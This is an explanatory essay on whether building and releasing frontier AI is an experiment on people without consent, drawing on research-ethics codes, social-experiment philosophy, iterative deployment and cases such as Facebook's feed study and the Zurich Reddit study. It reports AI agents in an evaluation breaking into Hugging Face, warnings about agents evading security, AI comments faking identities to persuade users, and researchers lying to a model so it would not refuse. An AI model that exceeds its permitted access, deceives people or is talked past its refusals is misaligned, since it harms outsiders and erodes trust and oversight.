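# Is AI development an experiment on humanity without its consent?

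## The charge, and the consent rules it appeals to

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of this work and decide largely for themselves when a system is safe enough to release. Some critics call this work an experiment on humanity without its consent. This charge rests on research ethics, the rules that judges, doctors and legislators drew up after the Second World War to govern studies on people. Those rules normally require informed consent, which is voluntary agreement by a competent person who knows and understands the important facts about what the researcher will do. A researcher who proceeds without it generally does wrong even if nobody is harmed.

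Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, made the charge in a lecture at the Technical University of Berlin on 6 November 2026. "We are all guinea pigs in an enormous experiment," he said, according to *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*, a short report in Radar Digital, a small online outlet. He added that about a dozen people are running the experiment. He argued that aircraft makers, builders and drug companies must demonstrate safety to independent evaluators, while AI companies do much of the evaluation of their own systems.

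Bengio, as reported, spoke of an experiment but did not use the word "consent". Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI industry, objects to the lack of consent in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, writing that the companies "unilaterally decided to unleash AI on the world without our permission or consent". Torres calls this tyranny, not an experiment. Torres recalls that in 2016 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told *The New Yorker* of a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. According to Torres, OpenAI never set one up.

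The charge makes two claims, that AI development is an experiment on people and that it imposes risk on them without their consent, and either can be true without the other. A factory that pollutes a river exposes people to risk without their consent, but it isn't experimenting on them. A drug trial is an experiment, but running one with willing volunteers doesn't in itself wrong anyone. Anyone who appeals to research ethics to make the charge has to establish both claims.

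Torres also moves between two meanings of consent. To show that the public would refuse, the essay cites a Glassdoor survey in which favourable views of AI among US employees fell from 81% in 2019 to 43%, and a 2026 Pew study in which half of US adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life and 10% felt more excited than concerned. Torres infers that a vote would probably end the whole effort. The surveys don't show that much, since a person can worry about a technology and still want it, or want it regulated. A vote would also settle only what a majority permits, whereas research ethics requires each person's consent, and people who lose a vote, on either side, have not consented to the result.

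The word "experiment" is also used more loosely. At a World Economic Forum panel in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari compared AI with the Industrial Revolution. According to the summary that accompanies Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), he said that "we" are conducting a massive historical experiment whose consequences may take decades or centuries to appear. If "we" are conducting it, the experimenters are also the subjects, and it is hard to see who has wronged whom. Bengio's version is an accusation because it attributes the experiment to a dozen people.

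### Three versions of the charge

Critics who speak of an experiment may have any of three groups in mind, and the evidence differs for each.

The user version of the charge concerns people who choose to use an AI product. Companies release systems whose effects on people they cannot fully predict, then watch what happens and adjust. OpenAI has long defended a form of this called iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in stages and learning from how the public uses them. The harms Torres lists include episodes of psychosis that AI appears to have induced in vulnerable people. Users have at least agreed to the terms of service, and most can stop using the product.

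The bystander version concerns people exposed to the effects of an AI system they did not choose to use. Its leading example is from July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The word "experiment" applies almost literally here, because a test affected people outside it. In an AFP interview published by The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*, Bengio called this kind of autonomous action the central threat and warned of agents that can get past security barriers and enter any company.

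The catastrophe version has the widest reach, because it holds that developing ever more capable systems exposes everyone alive to some chance of disaster, including people who have never touched a computer. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, from the same month as the Berlin lecture, Bengio argued that the companies do not really know how to deal with misalignment, his term for AI systems that do things that are bad for us. He compared the stakes to those of a war. He had told AFP that the destruction of humanity was an extreme case, and that the shutdown of a banking system would already be very serious.

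Developers concede part of this. Anthropic filed a preliminary prospectus for its stock-market listing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. In it, Radar Digital reports, the company acknowledges that sufficiently advanced systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks without adequate safeguards, and that its own safety measures may not prevent them all. These statements describe what could happen, and companies tend to write such documents defensively. But a prospectus discloses risks so that investors can decline to buy a stake in the company, whereas no one, investor or not, can decline exposure to these risks.

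Torres goes further and reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 25% chance that the technology kills everyone. This seems to overstate Amodei's view, since at an Axios event in September 2025 he gave the figure for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. Nobody has a tested method for producing such numbers, and some researchers find the alarm excessive. According to Digital Watch's summary of the Davos panel, the computer scientist Eric Xing argued that the physical world offers checkpoints and that people have historically adapted to new technologies. The panel's moderator, Nicholas Thompson, made the opposite case, observing that people tolerate perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear plant exploding, yet keep building AI amid predictions of around 10% that it might wipe them out. The catastrophe version of the charge can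 hold at a risk below 10%, as long as the risk is large enough that those who impose it owe everyone else an answer. How large that is remains in dispute.

A reply that answers one version of the charge can leave the others unanswered. A chatbot company can fairly say that users may close their accounts, but that reply doesn't apply to Hugging Face. The Hugging Face breach shows that a test can harm outsiders, but it supports forecasts of catastrophe only indirectly.

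### From Nuremberg to the review board

American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code in August 1947, at the end of a trial of twenty-three German defendants, twenty of them physicians. The charges included experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. At Dachau, experimenters had held prisoners in ice water and in low-pressure chambers that simulated high altitude. Experimenters elsewhere had infected prisoners with typhus. Many prisoners died. The defence argued that no settled international rule separated lawful from unlawful experiments, and pointed to American studies on prison inmates. The judges convicted sixteen defendants and included in their judgment the ten points of the Code, which any permissible experiment on people must satisfy.

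Point 1 makes the voluntary consent of the human subject "absolutely essential". The person must have the legal capacity to consent and be able to choose freely, without force, fraud, deceit or duress. Before agreeing, the person must learn the experiment's nature, duration, purpose and methods, the inconveniences and hazards one can reasonably expect, and the possible effects on their health. Everyone who initiates, directs or takes part in running the experiment has a personal duty to ensure all this, and they cannot delegate it.

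Point 5 bars experiments when there is prior reason to expect that they will kill or disable the subject. Under point 6, the risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem the experiment is meant to solve. Point 9 lets the subject end the experiment on reaching a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. Under point 10, the scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage if they have good reason to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. The other points cover matters such as preparation, the experimenters' qualifications and the need for the results.

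Two features of this list bear on AI. First, consent is necessary under the Code but never sufficient, because points 6 and 10 apply even to a subject who has agreed to everything. If frontier AI is an experiment, universal consent would not by itself make it permissible. Second, point 9 lets a subject end the experiment, not merely leave it. One man in a tank of ice water ends the experiment by leaving it, but when millions share a risk, one person's withdrawal would not end the experiment.

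The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. It was at first more permissive than the Nuremberg judges had been. It let a guardian consent for a person who could not, and where research formed part of a patient's treatment, it asked doctors to obtain consent only "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". Later revisions tightened the rules, and the 1975 version added review by an independent committee. The latest revision, of October 2024, replaces the word "subjects" with "participants" and asks researchers to engage with participants and their communities before, during and after a study. It also keeps the rule that the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of the individuals in the study. The word "participants" suits medical research but fits the charge against AI badly, because the complaint is that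 people are in the experiment without having chosen to take part.

A scandal prompted the rules in the United States. From 1932 to 1972, the Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to observe the course of the disease. The researchers misled the men about their condition and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard cure. Congress responded in 1974 by setting up a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report rests on three principles.

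Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as able to decide for themselves and to protect those who are less able to. The duty to seek informed consent follows from this principle. Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm where they can, maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gains from it. The men at Tuskegee bore risks for knowledge that would mostly help others. Torres makes a similar complaint about AI in a Truthdig article, arguing that a small elite would collect the rewards of superintelligence while everyone else faces the danger. That would be a failure of justice as well as of consent, so having people sign a consent form would not be enough to fix it.

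US federal agencies turned these principles into regulation. Fifteen departments and agencies adopted a shared policy, the Common Rule, in 1991, and a revised version took effect in 2018. It relies mainly on ethics review boards, which American law calls institutional review boards. These are independent committees that must approve research on people before it starts. A board has at least five members, including at least one who is not a scientist and at least one who has no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The board checks that the researchers have reduced the risks as far as sound design allows, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, that subjects are chosen fairly, and that the researchers will seek consent, which the board may waive under stated conditions. It can suspend a study that causes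 unexpected serious harm. Apart from consent, this is close to what Bengio finds missing in AI, which is someone other than the developer with the power to refuse.

### What informed consent consists of

Philosophers and regulators broadly agree on the parts of informed consent, though they divide them differently. The best-known analyses are in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (first published in 1979), by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, and *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Beauchamp.

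Competence is the ability to understand a choice and make a decision about it. It depends on the task, so a person may be competent to consent to a blood test but not to a risky trial. Young children lack it for most research, so their parents give permission for them, and researchers also ask older children to agree.

Disclosure requires the researcher to tell the person the study's purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and benefits, and alternatives. Under the revised Common Rule, the standard is what a reasonable person would want to know in order to decide. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody could meet any such standard for advanced AI, because nobody can predict what the systems will do.

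Comprehension is a separate requirement, because people can receive information without understanding it. In the early 1980s the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues interviewed patients who had agreed to take part in psychiatric studies. Even with the consent form in front of them, many believed that doctors would choose the treatment that was best for them, when it would be assigned at random.

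Voluntariness means that nobody coerces or manipulates the person into agreeing. Dependence can undermine it even without an open threat, which is why the American rules give prisoners extra protection. Workplace AI raises the issue in a mild form, since an employee whose manager orders them to use a chatbot is hardly using it voluntarily. Torres quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who has found that company AI policies make workers miserable more often than workers lose their jobs outright.

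Authorising something means giving permission for it, not just going along with it. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish autonomous authorisation, in which a person who understands a proposal intentionally permits it, from consent in the institutional sense, which exists once someone has followed the correct procedure. A person can meet the institution's requirements by signing a form while authorising very little, as many people do when they click "I agree" under a long document. The Common Rule is meant to ensure that consent meets both standards, and among other things it forbids consent forms in which subjects appear to give up their legal rights.

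Research subjects can also withdraw their consent. Under the Common Rule, they may stop participating at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled, so their participation depends on their continuing consent.

### Whom the rules bind

Most of these rules do not apply to a company that releases a product.

| Rule | Whom it binds | A private company releasing a general chatbot |
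|---|---|---|
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | No legislature enacted it; some courts cite it | No direct effect |
| Declaration of Helsinki (1964, revised 2024) | Physicians, as a professional standard; the association urges it on everyone in medical research | Outside, unless the company runs medical research |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 7 (1966) | States that ratified it, which must not allow "medical or scientific experimentation" without free consent | Reached only through a state's own law |
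| Common Rule (1991, revised 2018) | Research that a participating US agency conducts or funds | Outside |
| US Food and Drug Administration rules on human subjects | Trials of drugs, medical devices and other products that the agency regulates, whoever pays | Outside, unless the product counts as a medical device |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 (2024) | Developers who test certain high-risk systems, such as hiring software, in real conditions before sale | Outside in general |

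The Common Rule applies to publicly funded research meant to produce general knowledge, regardless of how many people are at risk. A federally funded university team studying whether a chatbot's tone lowers the mood of forty students would ordinarily have to submit its plan to a review board. A company that changes the tone for all its users does not have to, even though it exposes far more people. Some jurisdictions have gone further. Since 2002, Maryland has required anyone who does research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules, whatever the source of the funds.

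Consent rules can apply to private companies. After Pfizer tested an antibiotic on children during a 1996 meningitis epidemic, Nigerian families sued, alleging that the company had not obtained proper consent. In 2009 a US federal appeals court let the case proceed, holding that customary international law forbids medical experiments on people without their knowledge and consent. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the reach of the statute the families relied on, and the 2009 ruling concerned medical trials, so it offers little help to someone who wants to sue over a chatbot.

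Defenders of the industry can justify the line by arguing that ordinary commerce has its own law, which lets customers sue over defective or deceptive products, and that a society that demanded individual consent to every new product would have very few of them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, rejects that arrangement for AI. In remarks to *The Guardian* quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he called for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration that would require companies, before releasing a model, to provide good statistical evidence that it does more good than harm. He cited thalidomide, a 1950s sedative that caused severe birth defects, to argue that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it".

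The comparison is closer than Hinton's remark suggests. Thalidomide never won approval in the United States, but the company that hoped to sell it there supplied it to more than a thousand American doctors for what it called investigation. The doctors gave it to nearly 20,000 patients, many of whom did not know the drug was experimental. Congress responded in 1962 with a law that required drug companies to prove that their products work and, with some exceptions, required investigators to get consent from the people they tested drugs on. Legislators had decided that one kind of private product was dangerous enough to treat as research until somebody had shown otherwise. No legislature has done the same for general-purpose AI. But Hinton proposes evidence before release, and a regulator could demand that without asking the public for consent.

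Extending the Common Rule to AI companies would not address the catastrophe version of the charge either. Under the regulation, review boards are not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board might well read that as covering the eventual uses of a more capable AI system. It could then closely examine the risks to the few hundred people enrolled in a trial without considering what the finished system might do to everyone else.

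## When releasing a technology counts as an experiment

If legislators extended the Common Rule to AI companies, they would still have to decide which of the companies' activities count as research. Whether AI development is an experiment on people depends on the same question. Philosophers of technology apply the word "experiment" to any release whose effects people can discover only by living with it. American research law covers only investigations designed to produce general knowledge. Much of what AI companies do fits the philosophers' definition but not the legal one.

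### The idea of a social experiment

The broad definition comes from engineering ethics. In the textbook *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. They argued that engineers can't be sure how a product will perform or affect the people around it, and that they learn much of this after it has left the factory. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers need the informed consent of the people affected, which a representative group could give on their behalf.

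Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) traces the idea further back, to sociologists in Chicago around 1900. One of them, Albion Small, observed that social scientists, unlike laboratory scientists, mostly have their experiments arranged for them. In this sense, a city can undergo an experiment that nobody planned. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer applied a similar idea to modern technology in their 1994 article "Society as a laboratory". They wrote about real-world experiments and mainly stressed how hard it is to predict the risks of new technology.

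In 2007 a European expert group on science and governance, whose members included the sociologist Ulrike Felt, turned the idea into a political complaint. The group described society as being in "an unavoidably experimental state" that officials usually keep out of public view and negotiation. It wrote that serious ethical questions follow if citizens routinely become subjects in experiments "which are not called by name". This complaint, made fifteen years before the release of ChatGPT, is close to the present charge against AI.

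Van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its benefits and risks. Simulations and laboratory tests help, but large uncertainties often shrink only once the technology is in use. Introducing it is then a social experiment, even if nobody intends one. Releasing Google Glass, Google's computerised spectacles, was an experiment in this sense, but building a bridge to a known design is not. A technology can also be experimental in some of its effects and not in others. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects after more than fifty years of use, but that is little experience with waste that has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

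Frontier AI fits this definition almost automatically, since the most capable systems at any time are also among the newest. People have used chatbots to draft letters since late 2022 and have a fair idea of the effects. They know much less about how years of confiding in a chatbot affect a teenager, or what happens when many AI agents act for days without supervision. A new model can also behave differently from the one it replaces, so a model's good record is weaker evidence about its successor than a bridge's good record is about the next bridge of the same design.

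The definition is broad enough to cover genetically modified crops and sunscreens with nanoparticles, so it can't by itself show that AI developers are doing anything wrong. Van de Poel thinks some experimenting on society is unavoidable, and he sets out sixteen conditions for doing it acceptably.

### The control dilemma

His framing responds to the control dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. Later they know, but by then so much depends on the technology that changing it is hard. John Danaher illustrates the dilemma with the iPhone in *New Technologies as Social Experiments* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016). When Apple launched the phone in 2007, people could only speculate about its effects on privacy and attention, and within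 a decade smartphones were nearly everywhere.

One response to the dilemma is to get better at prediction. Van de Poel thinks this has limits, because even careful prediction leaves surprises. Prediction can also draw attention to thrilling but very unlikely scenarios. His example is "grey goo", the engineer Eric Drexler's idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet. Drexler later said that this was not very likely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

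The alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and correct it along the way. Van de Poel takes this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Popper preferred small experiments in a limited part of society to revolutionary change, and Lindblom argued that planners rarely know enough to do better than taking small steps.

Trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can reverse them. A company can correct a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, although too late for anyone already harmed. Nobody could correct the disaster that the catastrophe version of the charge describes. Some sceptics regard AI catastrophe as another grey goo, and if they are right, van de Poel's warning about thrilling scenarios applies to it. But Drexler played down his own scenario, while leading AI developers continue to warn about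 theirs as they build the technology.

### What American law counts as research

The Common Rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". According to the University of North Carolina's glossary *Human Subjects Research (HSR)*, research involves a human subject if the investigator gathers information about a living person by intervening or interacting with them and then uses or analyses it, or if the investigator works with a person's identifiable private information. The definition of research had the same wording before the 2018 revision, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2014). The revised rule doesn't define "generalizable knowledge". According to guidance from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College in Indiana, each institution sets its own standard, typically that the results should apply beyond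 the place or population studied.

Van de Poel's definition depends on how much people already know about a technology, and the one in American law on what the investigator is trying to find out. The table applies both definitions to four things AI companies do. The last column shows only whether the activity fits the Common Rule's definition, not whether the rule binds the company.

| Activity | Social experiment? | Research on human subjects? |
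|---|---|---|
| Training run: computers adjust a model, using large amounts of data, until it performs well | No, as long as the model affects nobody outside the company | Usually not, because the developer is studying a model |
| Internal test: staff or contractors probe a model before release | No, unless the test affects outsiders | No, unless the test also measures people |
| Staged release: the company gives the public access step by step | Yes, if experience can't show the effects beforehand | Only if the company designed it to produce general knowledge about people |
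| Randomised product test: the company assigns users at random to one of two versions | Only if at least one version is unfamiliar enough | Yes if the aim is general knowledge, doubtful if the aim is just to pick a version |

Neither definition covers a training run that stays inside the company. But training creates the abilities that the catastrophe version of the charge is about, and a system able to get past its developer's security would be dangerous even before its release. A critic who calls training an experiment on humanity therefore has to show that it already exposes people outside the company to risk. The Hugging Face breach showed that an internal test can do this.

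A lawyer could argue that customers become human subjects when a developer trains a model on their conversations, because the developer is using information that many of them expected to stay private. The developer would answer that it is studying the model and has no interest in learning about the customers.

The legal status of a staged release depends on the company's purpose. Suppose a company reads a sample of conversations to find out why its chatbot flatters people. It is improving a product if it only wants to correct the fault. The same reading looks like research, even though the risks to users are the same, if the company planned from the start to publish findings on how flattery affects lonely people.

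A randomised product test comes closest to what a scientist would call an experiment, since the company decides who gets which version and compares the results. But a test of two familiar greetings would reveal little about society, so van de Poel's definition doesn't cover it. Releasing an unfamiliar kind of AI agent to everyone at once does fit that definition, since it could change how people work and whom they trust, but it isn't research if the company collects no data on those changes.

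### Iterative deployment

OpenAI has described its own releases in terms close to van de Poel's. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that it can learn only so much in a lab, because it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology, and that learning from real-world use is a critical part of making AI systems safer. Two months earlier, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman gave another reason to release systems before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He argued that releasing weaker systems first gives people and institutions time to adapt and to work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low".

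In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nearly nine months because it feared misuse, and released progressively larger versions in the meantime. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had expected at the time that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, which called for unusual caution with the systems of the day. It now expects a series of gradually more capable systems, and argues that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

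Much of the case for iterative deployment depends on the expectation that abilities will grow smoothly. If they do, experience with a chatbot that makes things up will help with its successor. But if an important ability appears suddenly, such as reliably deceiving testers, years of experience with systems that lacked it may help little.

Matthew Raine challenged the claim about low stakes in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. His sixteen-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The family has sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him, and the company denies responsibility. Raine asked "Low stakes for whom?" after telling the senators that on the day Adam died, Altman had spoken publicly about deploying AI systems and getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low.

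Altman was comparing today's systems with future ones, and he may be right for society as a whole. Raine was asking about the people who are harmed. If a product seriously harms only one user in a million but has hundreds of millions of users, it will harm hundreds of people, and the stakes for each of them are very high.

OpenAI's best answer is that waiting also harms people. If companies kept their systems in the laboratory, society might one day have to handle a far more powerful system without having practiced on weaker ones. That is a good reason to learn from people's use of a system, but it doesn't settle who those people should be. A company could start with adult volunteers who know that the system is unproven, and widen access as it learns more, much as drug companies do. ChatGPT's release didn't follow that pattern. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million users about two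 months after its launch, too many to count as Popper's limited part of society.

### Does the framing help?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argued in a 2013 article in *Ethics, Policy and Environment* that new technologies should not be treated as social experiments. Van de Poel would have people ask whether a technology is an ethically acceptable social experiment, instead of whether it is ethically acceptable. Peterson objected that this gains nothing unless the new question is easier to answer, and it isn't obviously easier. People who disagree about whether to release a powerful AI agent will probably disagree, for the same reasons, about whether releasing it is an acceptable experiment.

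*Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013) replied to Peterson in the same issue, and begins by calling his objection seemingly straightforward. The best argument for changing the question is that the old one has to be answered before anyone knows enough to answer it. Without knowing how AI agents will change the labour market, people can still check whether the developer is monitoring the effects and could withdraw the agents. A research project at 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, proposed the experiment framing as a way out of a stalemate in which supporters and opponents of a technology both treat its introduction as a one-off decision.

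Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, returned to the dispute and criticised three possible motives for the framing. His textbook for engineers is more favourable to it. The chapter summary, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press), says that the new question might be easier to answer, but that no institution has ever formally tried the approach.

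Van de Poel's argument is more convincing than Peterson's for a chatbot that a company can update or withdraw, because careful monitoring can reveal problems that nobody would have predicted. Peterson's objection is harder to answer when a technology could cause a catastrophe. If a mistake could be irreversible, people have to decide before the release whether the risk is acceptable, even if they call the release an experiment.

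Peter Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that introducing a technology is a genuine experiment. In the natural and social sciences, he argues, an experimenter stands outside the system under study. She decides what kind of system it is, sets the conditions, and can start or stop the experiment, though she doesn't control the outcome. A new technology in society usually belongs to a larger system that includes people, laws and organisations. Kroes's example is an electricity supply, whose operators may go on strike or depart from the rules for their own reasons. Nobody controls such a system from outside. If its developers also keep redesigning the technology during use, it becomes unclear what people are learning and what they are learning about.

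AI companies fit part of this description. They change their models often, and their users, competitors and regulators affect what happens next. But a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone, which is more control than the designer of an electricity network has. The company gives up that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then keep a copy.

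Kroes concludes that people should be cautious about applying rules such as informed consent to new technologies. That is a reason not to move straight from "this is an experiment" to "this needs consent", since someone making that argument can easily take their idea of an experiment from van de Poel and their consent rule from medicine. Kroes's warning doesn't excuse the developers, though. If nobody can stop a release, it may not be an experiment in the scientific sense, but the people exposed to it have also lost a protection that research subjects normally have. Scientific experiments can escape control too, like the test Kroes mentions that led to the Chernobyl disaster.

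Joost Mollen's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), takes a position between these two. Mollen studies deliberate tests in everyday surroundings, such as trials of self-driving cars on public roads and of street lights meant to alter the mood of a nightlife area. People can become subjects of these tests just by walking down a street. He argues that such tests need ethics guidelines and independent oversight, as scientific research does, but that rules on consent and withdrawal often can't apply without severely changing the tests. Iterative deployment fits this category of test well, because OpenAI says openly that it releases systems partly to learn from their use.

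### Why people object to experiments

Psychological studies suggest that people object to experiments even when they accept both of the policies being compared. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants on subjects from healthcare to driverless cars. Participants read about a fictional decision-maker's choice and rated how appropriate it was. Some read that the decision-maker had adopted policy A for everyone, some that they had adopted policy B for everyone, and some that they were randomly assigning people to A or B to see which worked better.

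In the opening study, 413 people rated decisions by a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections from catheters. In one version the director had safety precautions printed on the back of doctors' badges, and in another the director put them on posters in the treatment rooms. On a scale from 1 to 5, the badges averaged 3.93 and the posters 4.35, but a random comparison of the two averaged only 2.74. Meyer and colleagues note that hospitals often classify such a project as quality improvement, which exempts it from the federal rules on review and consent.

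The pattern held in most of the other settings. In a scenario about retirement plans, 19.4% of participants objected to each policy and 36.8% to the test. For driverless cars, 11.5% objected to one policy, 19.0% to the other and 28.0% to the test. A scenario about basic income showed no clear difference. The researchers analysed participants' comments in four of the experiments. None of the descriptions mentioned consent, but 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy.

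Critics writing in Data Colada, a blog about research methods, offered a simpler explanation. Some people may object to A and others to B. If 5% of people dislike giving teachers a bonus and another 5% dislike giving them more holiday, 10% may object to a comparison of the two without objecting to experiments in general. Each participant in the 2019 studies had rated only one option, so those studies couldn't fully rule this out.

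Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, therefore asked 1,955 people to rate all three options. Across five experiments, 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. In four of the five, participants on average rated the test below even the policy they liked least. The exception was driverless cars, the scenario closest to AI. Opinion was also divided, with 44% ranking the test worst and 37% ranking it best.

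These findings are a reason to be careful with the word "experiment", which can make a practice sound worse than the alternatives. They apply less well to frontier AI, because the researchers chose pairs of policies that most people found acceptable, while critics of frontier AI object to the policy itself. Participants also had no option of doing nothing, whereas many critics want a system to be released later or not at all. Removing the word is one way to check whether it makes a complaint seem stronger than it should. Without it, a complaint about a random comparison of two harmless greetings becomes much weaker, but the complaint that a few companies are exposing everyone to a risk nobody understands is just as strong.

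### When nobody sets out to learn

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist and the lead author of the 2019 studies, had argued in a 2015 post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center that it is sometimes more ethical to run a randomised test on people who haven't agreed than to impose an untested policy on all of them because someone powerful has a hunch. She was responding to the outrage in 2014 when Facebook revealed that it had changed the emotional content that more than half a million users saw. Facebook alters its service every day, as Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) points out, and each change resembles a test in which the company never runs the other version.

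Meyer and colleagues recount that the education company Pearson drew public criticism for randomly assigning schools to three versions of its teaching software. Two versions displayed different encouraging messages, and the third displayed none. Students who saw no encouragement attempted more problems. If Pearson had assumed the messages would help and given them to everyone, few people would have complained, but the students would have had a worse product.

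By the same reasoning, an AI company that releases a system and ignores the results does worse than one that watches them. Both expose people to the same initial risk, but only the company that watches can discover that its chatbot is harming someone and change it. That company also can't claim ignorance if it sees evidence of serious harm and chooses to leave the system unchanged.

The wish to learn can also make things worse. At Tuskegee, researchers let the harm continue partly because they wanted the results. An AI company faces a milder conflict of this kind if it releases a system early to get data, or keeps a harmful feature running to complete a comparison. Whether learning improves a release depends on how the company uses the knowledge, and on whether it would have exposed the same people to the system anyway.

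A strict consent rule based on the legal definition of research would apply to a company that carefully studies its product's effects on people, but not to one that never studies them. A company could avoid the rule by describing its research as product improvement, or by not doing the research.

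## AI tests carried out on people who had not agreed

Facebook caused a scandal by publishing a study of its effects on people. For a week in January 2012, the company filtered the news feeds of 689,003 users to hide some posts containing positive or negative words. As Puschmann and Bozdag (2014) recount in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, the researchers then analysed about three million posts to see whether emotions spread from one person's writing to another's. The effect was real but tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly one fewer positive word per thousand. The users had no way of knowing about the experiment until the researchers published their results in June 2014.

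No ethics review board approved the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that the project fell outside its board's remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The authors treated acceptance of Facebook's terms as informed consent. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann replied that Facebook had neither properly described the research to its users nor given them a real chance to opt out. The lead author apologised for the distress, and Facebook later set up an internal review panel. Users hadn't agreed to let anyone test whether filtering their feeds could lower their mood, though they had joined a service that always filters feeds.

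### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further in deceiving people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The university has withheld the researchers' names, but their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the experiment.

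The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the first, AI models received only the post. In the second, another model first inferred the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and passed this profile to the models writing the replies. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted sixteen replies, and another model chose one through a knockout tournament. One of the researchers' accounts then posted it, typically about fifteen minutes after the original post, so that it looked like a person's reply.

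*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, an article by the technology news site 404 Media, quoted the instructions for the profiling model. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing, which suggests they knew what a properly run study would have needed.

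The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only the 478 that users didn't later delete. Personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, those from the specially trained model 9% and those by human commenters 3%. Profiling people, the most intrusive part of the study, therefore made almost no measurable difference. Because the researchers dropped more than half the posts, the success rates are too high if people whose minds hadn't changed were more likely to delete theirs. The Decoder, in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%. That is still well above the human figure, though the totals include comments that the researchers left out of their analysis.

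The accounts also claimed false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. After the story broke, Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release an archive of the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?* They found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived abuse, and that 65% appealed to personal experience, which the software can't have had. A language model labelled the comments. The researchers checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they tested the labels for personal experience less directly. Even if the true figures are somewhat lower, the false identities were too common to be a few oversights, and the Zurich team says it read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

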